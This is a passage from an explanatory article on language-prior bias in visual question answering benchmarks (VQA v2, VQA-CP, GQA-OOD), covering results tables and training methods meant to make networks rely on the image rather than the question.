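| Trained on v1, tested on v1 | 27.38 | 48.21 | 54.40 | 57.09 | 60.36 | 12.15 |
| Trained on v1, tested on v2 | 24.04 | 41.40 | 47.56 | 50.31 | 54.22 | 12.82 |
| Trained on half of v2, tested on v2 | 24.04 | 41.47 | 49.23 | 51.88 | 56.08 | 14.61 |
| Trained on all of v2, tested on v2 | 24.04 | 43.01 | 51.62 | 54.57 | 59.14 | 16.13 |

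When trained on VQA v1, every network scored six to seven points lower on the new test than on the old one. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the networks had been exploiting the prior. The question-only network's drop can't be explained by the new photographs, which may be harder to interpret, because that network doesn't use images. The networks that do use images lost about as much, as one would expect if the lost points had come from the prior.

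In the same comparison, changing only the test barely affected the vision gain, which for MCB went from 12.15 points to 12.82. MCB's gain rose to 14.61 with balanced training data and to 16.13 with twice as much of it. So the networks gained more from the images mainly after training on questions where guessing worked less well.

The figures for MCB overstate how much the image itself contributed. The question-only network is the 2015 network without its image branch, but MCB has better image features than the 2015 network and combines them with the question differently. The 2015 network's gain over the question-only network is smaller, and rose from 6.19 points on VQA v1 to 8.61 on VQA v2.

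Balanced training data helped most with yes/no questions. After training on VQA v1, MCB scored 81.20% on these questions in the VQA v1 test and 70.40% in the VQA v2 test. Training on half of VQA v2 raised the VQA v2 score to 74.89%, and training on all of it raised the score to 77.37%. On questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, training on half of VQA v2 gave 47.43%, no better than the 47.90% from training on VQA v1. Only training on the full set improved that score.

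Results on the official test questions support the same conclusion. Seeing the image improved the 2015 network's score on yes/no questions by only two points on VQA v1, but by more than six on VQA v2, from 67.01% to 73.46%.

### Do networks tell the two images apart?

The co-attention network answered both images correctly in 13.5% of pairs after training on VQA v1 and in 17.7% after training on VQA v2. It gave the same answer to both images in 59.9% of pairs after training on v1 and in 49.4% after training on v2. Because the two images in a pair have different correct answers, the network was wrong about at least one image whenever it repeated an answer.

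In an extended version of their paper, Goyal and colleagues analyzed the entries to the 2017 VQA Challenge, the first to use VQA v2. The best teams answered correctly for both images in about 50% of the pairs. MCB did so for 32.4% after training on VQA v1 and about 43% after training on VQA v2. One team got more pairs right than two others that had higher overall scores.

The winners of that challenge, Teney, Anderson and colleagues (2017), give a much lower figure for their own method in *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*. A single network scored 63.15% overall on the validation questions but had a pair accuracy of 34.66%. This network was trained on less data than their challenge entry. They also counted a pair only if both answers earned full credit, so pair accuracies from different papers are hard to compare unless the rule for a correct answer is the same.

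The strict version is still in use. *Enhanced Textual Feature Extraction for Visual Question Answering* (2024) defines it as follows, where B is the number of pairs:

pair accuracy = (number of pairs with full credit on both images) / B

In tests by Teney and colleagues, better image features improved their network far more than a training order designed around the pairs. Replacing one set of features for the whole image with separate features for the objects in it, and letting the network weigh them, raised pair accuracy from 25.93% to 34.66% and the overall score by seven points. The researchers also put both halves of each pair in the same training batch, hoping the network would learn from the contrast, but this barely changed the overall score and improved pair accuracy only slightly.

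Goyal and colleagues also tried to get a network to find the second photograph itself. They ran an ordinary VQA network on the 24 similar photographs and ranked them by the probability it assigned to its original answer, lowest first, so the photograph that the worker had picked should come near the top. It was among the first five 21.65% of the time, compared with 20.79% for a random order. The test is a little unfair, because several of the 24 may have been valid choices and the network may also assign its answer a low probability when the question makes no sense for a photograph. Still, the network's probabilities were almost no help in finding a photograph that a person could pick out by looking.

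### Why a blind network still scored 67% on yes/no questions

With perfect pairs and one correct answer for each image, no question-only network could score above 50% on yes/no questions. On the VQA v2 test, the question-only network scored 67.01% on these questions.

Much of the difference comes from the scoring rule. Suppose all ten people answer "yes" for the first image, while six answer "no" and four answer "yes" for the second. The most common answers differ, so the images form a valid pair. But four matching answers are enough for full credit, so a model that outputs "yes" both times scores 100% on both images.

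Always answering "yes" scored 61.20% on these questions. If "yes" was the majority answer to about half of them, the other 11 points came from partial credit. The question-only network scored nearly six points higher, so the wording of the questions still helped predict the answers.

The remaining prior is probably in the questions outside true pairs. If these make up a fifth of the yes/no questions, as they do of the whole dataset, a blind network could match the majority answer on all of them and on half of the rest, or 60% overall. If its other answers earned partial credit at the same rate as always saying "yes", it would score about 69%. The network's 67% is close to this limit, which suggests that either it guessed the unpaired questions very well or more than a fifth of the yes/no questions lack a true partner.

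The disagreement between annotators also affects the strict form of pair accuracy. *Learning to Compose Dynamic Tree Structures for Visual Contexts* (2018) uses a subset of VQA v2 made up of such pairs and describes it as strictly removing bias that comes from the question. But in the example above, a blind model that answers "yes" earns full credit on both images, so the pair counts as correct. Blind models are certain to have a pair accuracy of zero only if each image has one acceptable answer.

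Goyal and colleagues say that VQA v2 reduces the prior but does not eliminate it. They also point out that they balanced each question individually, so the answers to a whole type of question can still be uneven, with the same skew in the training and test data.

### Where VQA v2 stands now

At first, VQA v2 separated models better than VQA v1 had on the questions most affected by the prior. The top four entries' scores on yes/no questions spanned 0.15 points in the 2016 challenge and 3.47 points in 2017, on VQA v2. The range for number questions grew from 1.51 to 3.19 points, but the range for the remaining questions shrank from 7.03 to 0.75 points.

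Scores are now much higher. *Molmo2* (2026) introduced a family of open vision-language models and compared them with other models on the VQA v2 validation questions and on harder benchmarks. The table shows some of the VQA v2 scores, in percent, next to scores on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions.

| Model | VQA v2 | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | 87.0 | 53.0 |
| Molmo-72B | 86.5 | 54.1 |
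| Molmo-7B-D | 85.6 | 45.3 |
| MolmoE-1B | 83.9 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5 | 79.7 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.1 | 85.2 |

The best of these scores are above the 83.30% that people achieved on VQA v1 under the same scoring rule. The order is also odd, because MolmoE-1B, a small model from the previous Molmo family, scores almost ten points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on VQA v2 but 50 points lower on MMMU.

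The small model probably scores higher on VQA v2 because the benchmark rewards the exact short answers its annotators gave. The model is unlikely to be better at seeing what is in everyday photographs. A model trained on questions from the dataset can learn to write "tan" where people usually wrote "tan", while a more capable model without that training may give a correct answer in different words and get no credit. MMMU also depends heavily on knowledge, so models would rank differently on the two benchmarks even with perfect scoring.

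VQA v2 still separates some models within the same family. GPT-5 scores 7.6 points higher than GPT-5 mini, and Gemini 3 Pro scores seven points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. There is little room for improvement near the top. Molmo-72B has about ten times as many parameters as Molmo-7B-D but scores only 0.9 points higher, although it leads by almost nine points on MMMU.

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared much smaller models and also found a modest difference. On 2,000 questions from VQA v2, it reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 7.8 points higher than SmolVLM2-500M, which is about one-fourteenth its size. The study also sorted wrong answers by type, and attributed 20.4% of the larger model's errors to prior bias, compared with 4.2% of the smaller one's. That would fit a stronger language model having stronger priors, but the study did not check how consistent its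 error labels were.

In *DatBench* (2026), the company DatologyAI examined 33 datasets for vision-language models and called VQA v2 a "legacy baseline". Models could still answer over 70% of VQA v2's questions correctly without the images.

This is consistent with the limit of one half, which applies to a single model that gives one answer per question. If one blind model always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", each is right on half of a perfectly paired set of yes/no questions, and every question is answered correctly by one of them. *DatBench* evaluates 27 models, so the share of questions that at least one model can answer blind could be much higher than any single model's blind score. Combining models' correct answers has a similar effect when the models see the images. In the 2017 challenge, at least one of the ten best entries was right on 85.3% of the questions, while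 the winner scored about 69%.

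## What happens when the common answers change between training and test?

VQA v2 weakened the language prior, but the answers that were common in training were still common in the test, so a model could still benefit from memorizing their frequencies. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) divided the same questions differently, so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors". Every existing model they tested scored at least 23 points lower on it.

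### How VQA-CP is made

The researchers merged the training and validation questions of each VQA dataset, because the answers to the official test questions are not public. They then grouped the questions by question type (the opening words) and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group only if they have the same answer, such as "white".

Each group goes as a whole to either training or test. To keep the test from depending on words that a model has never met, the program keeps a list of words that appear in the test groups but not yet in training. It works as follows:

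1. Put the next unassigned group in the test, and add the words in its question type and answer to the list.
2. Find the unassigned group that contains the most words on the list, and put it in training.
3. Repeat until the test has about a third of the dataset, then put everything left over in training.

Suppose 100 questions start with "What color", and the answer is "white" for 40 of them, "black" for 30, "red" for 20 and "blue" for 10. The program puts the "black" group in the test and adds "what", "color" and "black" to the list. Another question type, "What color is", also has a group with the answer "black", which goes to training because it contains all three words. The program then puts the "red" group in the test and adds "red" to the list. If the test is now large enough, the "white" and "blue" groups go to training.

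| "What color" questions | White | Black | Red | Blue | Score for always answering "white" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary division, training and test | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| VQA-CP training | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| VQA-CP test | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

A model can still learn what black looks like from questions of the "What color is" type, even though "black" is never the answer to a training question of the "What color" type.

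In VQA-CP v2, "white" and "black" are common training answers to "What color" questions, while "red" is the most common test answer. For "What sport" questions, the most common answer changes from "tennis" to "baseball". Excluding words such as "is" and "the", about 99% of the words in the test questions also occur in training, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers. The dataset has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions.

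Nearly every test photograph also appears in training with other questions. The merged data contain about 123,000 photographs, of which roughly 121,000 appear in training and 98,000 in the test. But the new division splits many of VQA v2's complementary pairs, because the two halves of a pair have different answers and so belong to different groups.

### How far the scores fell

Agrawal and colleagues trained each model once on VQA v2 and once on VQA-CP v2. The question-only network, the 2015 network and MCB are the same ones compared earlier on VQA v1 and v2. SAN (Stacked Attention Networks) uses the question to weight parts of the image in two rounds. A neural module network combines small networks for tasks such as finding or counting, arranged according to the question's grammar. Scores are in percent.

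| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 23.30 |
| Question-only network | 43.01 | 15.95 | 27.06 |
| 2015 network | 51.61 | 19.73 | 31.88 |
| Neural module network | 51.62 | 27.47 | 24.15 |
| SAN | 52.02 | 24.96 | 27.06 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 23.38 |

Guessing the most common training answer for each question type scores 8.76% on VQA-CP, even though that guess is never the majority answer to a test question of that type. The score is above zero because annotators disagree and minority answers earn partial credit.

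The order of the models also changed. SAN was slightly ahead of the neural module network on VQA v2 and 2.5 points behind it on VQA-CP v2. The 2015 network and the neural module network were 0.01 points apart on VQA v2 but nearly eight points apart on VQA-CP v2. So models with nearly the same score on VQA v2 can differ considerably in how much they depend on the frequency of answers in training.

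Most of MCB's loss was on yes/no questions, where it fell from 77.91% to 41.01%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. On questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers, it fell less, from 51.76% to 40.57%. On number questions, every network scored between 11% and 12%, about the same as the question-type guess. The largest drop was in VQA-CP v1, where all the models lost about 70 points on questions starting "Is there a", which usually have the answer "no" in training and "yes" in the test.

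Pretraining on captioned images did not prevent the drop in accuracy. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) tested several versions of two pretrained models, ViLBERT and ALBEF. Their accuracy was 22 to 26 points lower on VQA-CP than on VQA v2. The best version of ALBEF fell from 72.1% to 49.6%.

### What the fall shows

In these comparisons, the two copies of each model were trained differently and tested on different questions. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, removed the difference in training by using a single network, trained on VQA-CP with 8,000 of the training questions held back. It scored 64.73% on the held-back questions and 38.82% on the VQA-CP test.

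The VQA-CP test questions don't seem to be harder in themselves than those in VQA v2. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) tested PaliGemma-3B, a small vision-language model, before any fine-tuning on VQA, and it scored 54.42% on VQA v2 and 54.29% on VQA-CP. After fine-tuning on VQA v2, it scored 86.29% and 86.21%, respectively. The VQA-CP test contains many questions from the VQA v2 training set, so the 86.21% isn't evidence of robustness. A model faces a change in common answers only if it was trained on VQA-CP's own training questions.

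The fall in accuracy therefore comes from the mismatch between training and test frequencies. A bigger fall does not necessarily mean that a model answers more questions without the image, because a model that uses every image can lose as much accuracy as one that sees none. A survey, *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), therefore goes too far in saying that "performance drops directly reveal the extent of shortcut learning".

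The reason is in how a good guesser combines the two sources of information. By Bayes' rule, the probability of answer a, given question q and image I, is proportional to a product:

P(a | q, I) ∝ P(I | a, q) · P(a | q)

The first factor is how well the image fits the answer, and the second is the language prior. Suppose a model reads the color correctly 80% of the time on the same 90 yellow and 10 green bananas. When it reads "green", the weight for green is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight for yellow is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so "yellow" is still the better answer. The model does best by always answering "yellow", which scores 90%, while answering with the color it reads would score 80%.

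If the test frequencies are reversed to 10 yellow and 90 green, roughly as in VQA-CP, the model's accuracy drops from 90% to 10%, as would that of a model that never received an image. If its vision were right 95% of the time, the image would outweigh the prior (0.095 against 0.045), and the model would score 95% on both tests. A large drop can therefore result from moderately poor vision combined with sensible use of the training data.

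VQA-CP is harsher than this example. In the table above, "black" never occurs in training as an answer to "What color" questions, so a model that learned the exact training frequencies would give it zero probability, even when the object is black. Real networks can give such answers only because they carry over what they learned from other types of question.

Still, the fall shows that much of these models' accuracy on VQA v2 depended on the test having the same answer frequencies as the training data. MCB kept a 20-point lead over the question-only network on VQA-CP, so it must have been using the images for a good share of its answers.

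High scores on VQA-CP are ambiguous too. *An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering* (2023) found that the later words of a question contribute more to the bias than the opening words, but VQA-CP groups questions only by their opening words. A model that failed to learn from the opening words could therefore score higher on VQA-CP without using the image any better. Researchers also later raised scores by exploiting the test set's answer frequencies, which are roughly the inverse of those in training.

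### A model that separates seeing from choosing the kind of answer

Agrawal and colleagues also designed a model, Grounded Visual Question Answering (GVQA), that makes the prior harder to memorize. It keeps apart two things that a question specifies: what to look for in the image, and what kind of answer would fit. For "What color is the dog?" it works like this:

1. A simple rule removes the opening words, leaving "dog". The visual part receives only this remainder and the image. It finds the relevant region and scores about 2,000 concepts, such as "black", "dog" and "furry".
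2. A second part receives the whole question but no image, and picks one of 50 clusters of answers, in this case colors.
3. A third part combines the two and returns "black", the recognized concept that is also a color.

The visual part never receives the words "What color is the", so it can't learn that "white" is the usual answer to such questions. For yes/no questions such as "Is the person wearing shorts?", GVQA instead extracts the word "shorts" and checks whether the visual part has recognized shorts in the image.

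GVQA is built on SAN and scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, compared with 24.96% for SAN. MCB, which has stronger image features, scored higher, at 36.33%. GVQA also beat SAN by an average of 7.14 points on four other random divisions of VQA v2, so its advantage over SAN was not specific to one division.

Nearly all of the improvement was on yes/no questions, where the score rose from 38.35% to 57.99%. The score rose by about 2.5 points on number questions and by less than half a point on the remaining questions. In an experiment on VQA-CP v1, replacing the step that extracts a word such as "shorts" from the question with an ordinary network that reads the question lowered the yes/no score from 64.72% to 35.96%. GVQA seems to have done better mainly because it had to check whether the thing named in the question was in the image, and much less because it was better at recognizing colors or objects.

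On ordinary VQA v2, GVQA scored 48.24% and SAN 52.02%. Agrawal and colleagues expected GVQA to score lower, since SAN can use the prior there and GVQA is designed not to. But I doubt giving up the prior explains the whole difference.

GVQA's separate parts also introduce errors. On VQA-CP v1, the part that picks the kind of answer chose the right cluster for only 54% of questions, and an error there usually makes the final answer wrong. GVQA still scored 3.14 points higher than SAN on the yes/no questions in VQA v2.

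The two models also got different questions right. Always picking the better of their two answers would give a score of 61.96% on VQA v2, compared with 56.68% for two copies of SAN. Picking correctly is hard, though, and multiplying the two models' confidences gave 52.96%, only half a point more than combining two SANs in the same way.

### Scoring rare and common answers separately

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, objected that the changes in VQA-CP do not resemble anything in the real world. Roses are mostly red in the training data, and they will mostly be red afterwards. Their benchmark, GQA-OOD, leaves the training data alone and divides the test questions into those with common answers and those with rare ones. (OOD stands for "out-of-distribution", meaning test data with different statistics from the training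 data.)

GQA-OOD uses GQA, a dataset whose questions a program generated from detailed annotations of photographs. The annotations allow questions to be grouped much more finely than by their opening words. Questions about the color of roses and the color of violets are in separate groups, so "red" can be a common answer in one and rare in the other.

The researchers kept only the groups with lopsided answers. They measured this by dividing the entropy of a group's answers by the largest value it could have with d different answers:

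normalized entropy = −Σ_i p_i log p_i / log d

A value of 1 means all the answers are equally common, and the researchers kept only groups with values below 0.9. Within each group, an answer counts as rare, or in the "tail", if it occurs at most 1.2 times as often as the average answer. The rest are the "head".

Suppose a group has 100 questions about the color of a rose, and the answer is red for 70 of them, white for 20, yellow for 6 and blue for 4. The group's normalized entropy is 0.63, so the group stays in. Each answer occurs 25 times on average, which puts the limit at 30. "Red" is therefore in the head, and the other three colors are in the tail.

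The test has 1,733 head questions and 1,063 tail questions. The table shows some of the results, in percent. BUTD and MCAN are networks with attention over the objects in an image, and LXMERT is a pretrained model.

| Model | Common answers | Rare answers | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the group | 24.1 | 17.8 | 6.3 |
| Question-only network | 34.8 | 24.0 | 10.8 |
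| BUTD | 49.1 | 42.1 | 7.0 |
| MCAN | 53.4 | 46.5 | 6.9 |
| LXMERT | 57.7 | 49.8 | 7.9 |

These differences are far smaller than the drops on VQA-CP, partly because the definition of "rare" is broad. As the researchers narrowed it to the rarest answers, accuracy fell to about 30 points below the overall score. LXMERT gave a common answer instead of the correct rare one for 25% of questions under the broad definition and 42% under a much stricter one.

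One model's accuracy hardly declined. It received the annotators' list of the objects in each photograph instead of the photograph itself, which in effect gave it perfect object recognition. This fits the banana calculation, in which the prior stops mattering once vision is good enough. But the other models may have declined because they were trained on few pictures of rare things and so recognized them badly. The model with the annotations didn't need to recognize anything, so its result is consistent with both explanations.

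GQA-OOD is limited by its synthetic syntax and small vocabulary, and the question-only network still got 24% of the rare answers right. Comparing a model's total scores on GQA-OOD and GQA is also misleading. Huang and colleagues found that PaliGemma, after fine-tuning on GQA, scored 13 points lower on GQA-OOD than on GQA, but the gap was already 12 points before fine-tuning, so most of it can't come from answer frequencies learned in fine-tuning. GQA-OOD has a larger share of open questions, which may account for some of the gap.

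### Should a model use the prior when the image is unclear?

Critics object to relying on language priors because they fail without warning. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* argues that a model that has learned to ignore the image may be passable on a benchmark with the same biases as its training data, but would be of little use in a world full of brown grass and gray skies. Kervadec and colleagues call answers based on statistical biases "educated guesses" and do not count them as reasoning.

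But people often make educated guesses. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) cites research in which people weighted conflicting perceptual cues by their reliability, often close to the ideal. Even VQA-CP's creators did not want to eliminate priors. They suggested that future models could fall back on knowledge such as "grass is usually green" when unsure what is in the image.

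Some questions can't be answered without relying on what is typical. A single photograph often doesn't determine an object's real size, because a small object nearby can look the same as a large one far away. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) tested models on such measurements and found that a strong language prior explained much of the achievable score. On one of its two sets of photographs, large vision-language models did no better than a language model given only text. Using typical sizes is reasonable here, but a correct estimate is then weak evidence that the model used the picture.

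In *Counterfactual VQA*, Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020) propose a compromise that separates "good" language context, such as knowing that a "what color" question needs a color, from "bad" language bias, such as tying bananas to yellow. VQA-CP mostly fits this distinction, since the answer to a "what color" question is still a color in the test set, and GVQA relies on this. But the "bad" bias often gives the right answer. If a photograph is too dark to show a banana's color, "yellow" is the best answer available.

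Whether a model should rely on the language prior depends on how likely the training frequencies are to hold where the model is used. Suppose a model's vision is right 80% of the time. If nine bananas in ten are still yellow, always answering "yellow" is 10 points more accurate than trusting the image, but if the proportions are reversed, it is 70 points less accurate. If those are the only two possibilities, relying on the prior gives higher expected accuracy only when the chance that the old frequencies still hold is above 87.5%. VQA-CP tests models when the frequencies have changed, while ordinary VQA v2 tests them when the frequencies hold.

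Both sides could accept a model that relies less on the prior as the image gets clearer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested six models on pictures of objects in unusual colors, weakening the color evidence in steps. In five of the six, the object's usual color influenced answers more as the evidence weakened, which is the right direction. It still had some influence in the clearest pictures, where there was no need to guess.

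## Did training against the prior make models look at the image?

GVQA needed a special design to keep it from memorizing the prior. Other researchers kept ordinary networks but trained them differently. Accuracy on VQA-CP v2, where the common answers change between training and test, rose from about 40% in 2018 to over 55% in 2020. But most of the gain was on yes/no and number questions, where a program can score well without any image by guessing answers that were rare in training.

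### Training beside a question-only network

Several methods train a question-only network alongside the main one. The question-only network learns the prior, and training uses its predictions to discourage the main network from relying on that prior.

In *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, the question-only network is trained to predict the answer from the main network's encoding of the question. The main network is trained to answer correctly while changing that encoding so that the question-only network fails. If this pressure is too strong, the encoding no longer even indicates that the answer to a "what color" question should be a color. A second term therefore rewards the main network for being more certain with the image than the question-only network is without it.

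This removed information about the answer. A question-only network scored 24.84% on the training questions with SAN's ordinary encoding and 13.85% with the altered one. But the overall accuracy of BUTD, the network with attention over objects, rose only from 39.74% to 41.17% on VQA-CP v2. Its accuracy rose 23 points on yes/no questions but fell from 46.05% to 35.48% on "other" questions (neither yes/no nor number). Published scores imply that "other" questions make up about 56% of this test, yes/no questions 29% and number questions 15%.

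### RUBi and two bananas

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, used the question-only network to change how much the main network learns from each example. The question-only network produces a number for every possible answer, and the function σ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1. These values form a mask that multiplies the main network's answer scores:

masked score of answer a = (main network's score for a) × σ(question-only output for a)

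During training, the loss is −ln p, where p is the correct answer's probability under the masked scores. Cadene and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What color is the banana?", for which the mask gives "yellow" a value of 0.8 and other colors less. The table shows their two examples, with the probabilities for the green banana calculated from its losses.

| | Probability of the correct answer, without mask | With mask | Loss without mask | Loss with mask |
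|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow banana | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Green banana | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 1.20 |

For the yellow banana, the mask already favors the correct answer, so the main network has little error left to correct. For the green banana, the mask favors the wrong answer, so the main network has to lower its score for "yellow" or raise its score for "green" to reduce the loss. It can determine when to do so only from the image.

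Suppose a training set has 90 yellow and 10 green bananas with these losses. Without the mask, the green bananas account for 26% of the total loss (6.9 of 26.7). With it, they account for 69% (12 of 17.4), so the exceptions dominate the learning.

After training, RUBi discards the question-only network and uses the main network's scores without the mask. On VQA-CP v2, RUBi raised the accuracy of the researchers' own baseline network from 38.46% to 47.11%. Accuracy rose from 42.85% to 68.65% on yes/no questions and from 12.81% to 20.28% on number questions, but stayed at about 43.2% on "other" questions. The whole gain came from questions with few possible answers. A much simpler remedy achieved 42.11% by sampling the training questions so that answers were equally common within each question type.

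Cadene and colleagues also compared where their networks attended with maps of the regions that people had found relevant. With RUBi, the rank correlation rose from 0.431 to 0.443 for their baseline and fell from 0.449 to 0.446 for BUTD. People's maps correlate with each other at 0.623, so there was room for improvement. These networks were trained on VQA v1, so the comparison doesn't directly cover the VQA-CP results, but it gives no sign that networks learned where to look from RUBi.

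### Dividing out the prior

Learned-mixin, a 2019 method by Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, multiplies the two networks' outputs during training. In the notation of Niu and colleagues, the combined score amounts to

σ(main network's score for a) × σ(question-only score for a)^g

where g is a weight that the system sets for each example. At test time, only the main network answers.

This could work because the product has the same form as Bayes' rule. If the question-only network already supplies the prior, the main network only has to learn how well the image fits each answer.

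The earlier model that reads a banana's color correctly 80% of the time did best in training by always answering "yellow". When it reads "green", dividing out the prior leaves 0.8 for green and 0.2 for yellow, so it answers "green". It now scores 80% whether most bananas are yellow or most are green, whereas always answering "yellow" scored 90% in the first case and 10% in the second. It reads color no more accurately than before, but its answers now depend on the image. Even a method that works perfectly can therefore be expected to lose some in-distribution accuracy.

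The weight g can shrink, which switches off the question-only part. Adding an entropy penalty to keep that part active raised Learned-mixin's accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 48.78% to 52.01%. But the penalty reduced accuracy on ordinary VQA v2 from 63.26% to 56.35%, and yes/no accuracy there from 81.16% to 65.06%. Niu and colleagues interpret these drops as overcorrection.

### Subtracting the question's direct effect

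Niu and colleagues objected that discarding the question-only network also discards the "good" language context. Their method, counterfactual VQA, keeps that network at test time. It asks what score each answer would get if the system had the question but no information from the image, and subtracts this from the ordinary score:

adjusted score = score(question, image) − score(question, no image)

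The second term is the question's direct effect on the answer. A network can't process a missing image, so the method substitutes a constant that is the same for every answer. In one version, replacing this constant with values that follow the training frequencies cut accuracy from 55.05% to 38.06%.

Niu and colleagues combine the scores in two ways, one of which is to add them and take log σ of the sum. Suppose the question alone contributes 2 to "yellow" and −1 to "green", and the constant for the missing image is zero. The adjusted score of each color is then log σ(question + image) − log σ(question).

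| Photograph | Image's contribution (yellow, green) | Answer before subtraction | Adjusted score, yellow | Adjusted score, green | Answer after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly yellow | 2, 0 | yellow | 0.11 | 0 | yellow |
| Clearly green | 0, 2 | yellow | 0 | 1.00 | green |
| Unclear | 1, 1 | yellow | 0.08 | 0.62 | green |

The subtraction corrects the answer for the green banana and keeps the correct answer for the yellow one. In the last row, the image favors neither color, and the method picks the color that the question makes unlikely. This happens because σ flattens as it approaches 1, so an answer that already has a high score gains little from further evidence. Picking the unlikely answer usually improves accuracy on VQA-CP, where answers that are rare in training are often common in the test set.

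Niu and colleagues' results suggest that their highest-scoring system owed its yes/no accuracy partly to the change in answer frequencies between training and test. It scored 90.61% on yes/no questions in the VQA-CP v2 test, but only 66.24% on yes/no questions with the same answer frequencies as its training data. A system that relies on the image should not do better because the frequencies change. On "other" questions, this system scored 45.61%, compared with 43.20% for the network it was built on.

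The second way of combining the scores gives a more convincing result when applied to BUTD. The resulting model scored 49.74% on the test and 65.47% in-distribution, where an ordinary BUTD network scores about the same. On yes/no questions, it scored slightly lower on the test (74.81%) than in-distribution (79.09%).

Vosoughi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Cross Modality Bias in Visual Question Answering*, criticized counterfactual VQA for correcting only the bias from language. They report that it sometimes names a prominent object in the picture when the question calls for a number or a "yes" or "no". Their variant, which also removes a bias from the image, raised accuracy on number questions from 21.50% to 59.13% on the same base network, but accuracy on "other" questions rose by only 0.4 points.

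### Rewarding sensitivity to the right regions

Two more methods from 2019 were designed to train networks to use the relevant parts of an image. HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), by Selvaraju and colleagues, uses maps of the image regions that people found important for a question. SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning), by Wu and Mooney, can use the same maps, but it worked better with regions derived from people's written explanations.

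HINT and SCR both measure how sensitive an answer is to a region, meaning how much the answer's probability would change if the region's features changed slightly. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) defines this sensitivity as the sum of the derivatives of the answer's probability with respect to those features. HINT penalizes the network when its ranking of regions by sensitivity differs from people's ranking. SCR needs only the set of important regions. It penalizes the network if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or if a wrong answer is more sensitive than the correct one to the region that matters most for the correct answer.

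Each method improved BUTD by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP v2. If the human guidance had caused the gain, misleading guidance should have prevented it. Shrestha and colleagues tested this by retraining the methods with inverted maps, which mark the least relevant regions as the most important, and with random values. They averaged every result over five runs.

They also devised a regularizer (an extra training term that discourages certain solutions) that does not use regions. On a fixed 1% of the training questions, it pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, toward zero. The table shows accuracies in percent. The first four columns of figures come from VQA-CP v2, and the last from networks trained on VQA v2.

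| Training | Training questions | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BUTD | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 61.3 |
| SCR, irrelevant cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 59.1 |
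| SCR, random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.4 |
| Regularizer without cues | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 62.6 |

HINT worked equally well with human, irrelevant and random cues. Drawing new random values in every pass through the data also gave 48.1%, so the network didn't need to look consistently at the same wrong place. Statistical tests found no significant difference between the versions. The versions also tended to get the same questions right and wrong. HINT with human cues and HINT with irrelevant cues were both right or both wrong on 89.7% of the test, compared with 83.6% for HINT and the ordinary network.

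Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by weakening the prior the network has learned. "No" is the more common yes/no answer in the VQA-CP v2 training data and "yes" is more common in the test data, so anything that reduces the tendency to answer "no" raises the score. Nearly all of the gain comes from yes/no questions. On number questions, every version scored between 11% and 14%, although counting depends heavily on finding the right objects.

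They add that a network with real grounding would improve on both the training and test questions, and none of these did. That argument is much weaker than the comparison with random cues, which changes only the information about where to look, because the banana model above lost accuracy on its training distribution when it began to follow the image.

SCR scored the same overall with human and random cues, but with human cues it did better on "other" questions (48.0% compared with 45.1%) and worse on yes/no questions. Human cues may therefore have protected some accuracy on open questions, though they raised it by less than a point over the ordinary network.

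Shrestha and colleagues also checked how often a correct answer depended on a relevant region. They counted an answer as properly grounded if the region that most influenced it was among the three most relevant according to human annotations. Only 29.76% of HINT's correct answers and 19.78% of SCR's met this condition. The two figures rest on different annotations, so they don't show that HINT is better grounded. Both methods did better with human cues than with the other kinds. The condition is somewhat strict, because regions can overlap and a network may recognize the right object through a region outside the top three. Even so, the low percentages are evidence against the idea that these methods improved accuracy by directing the network to the relevant regions.

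### Guessing against the training frequencies

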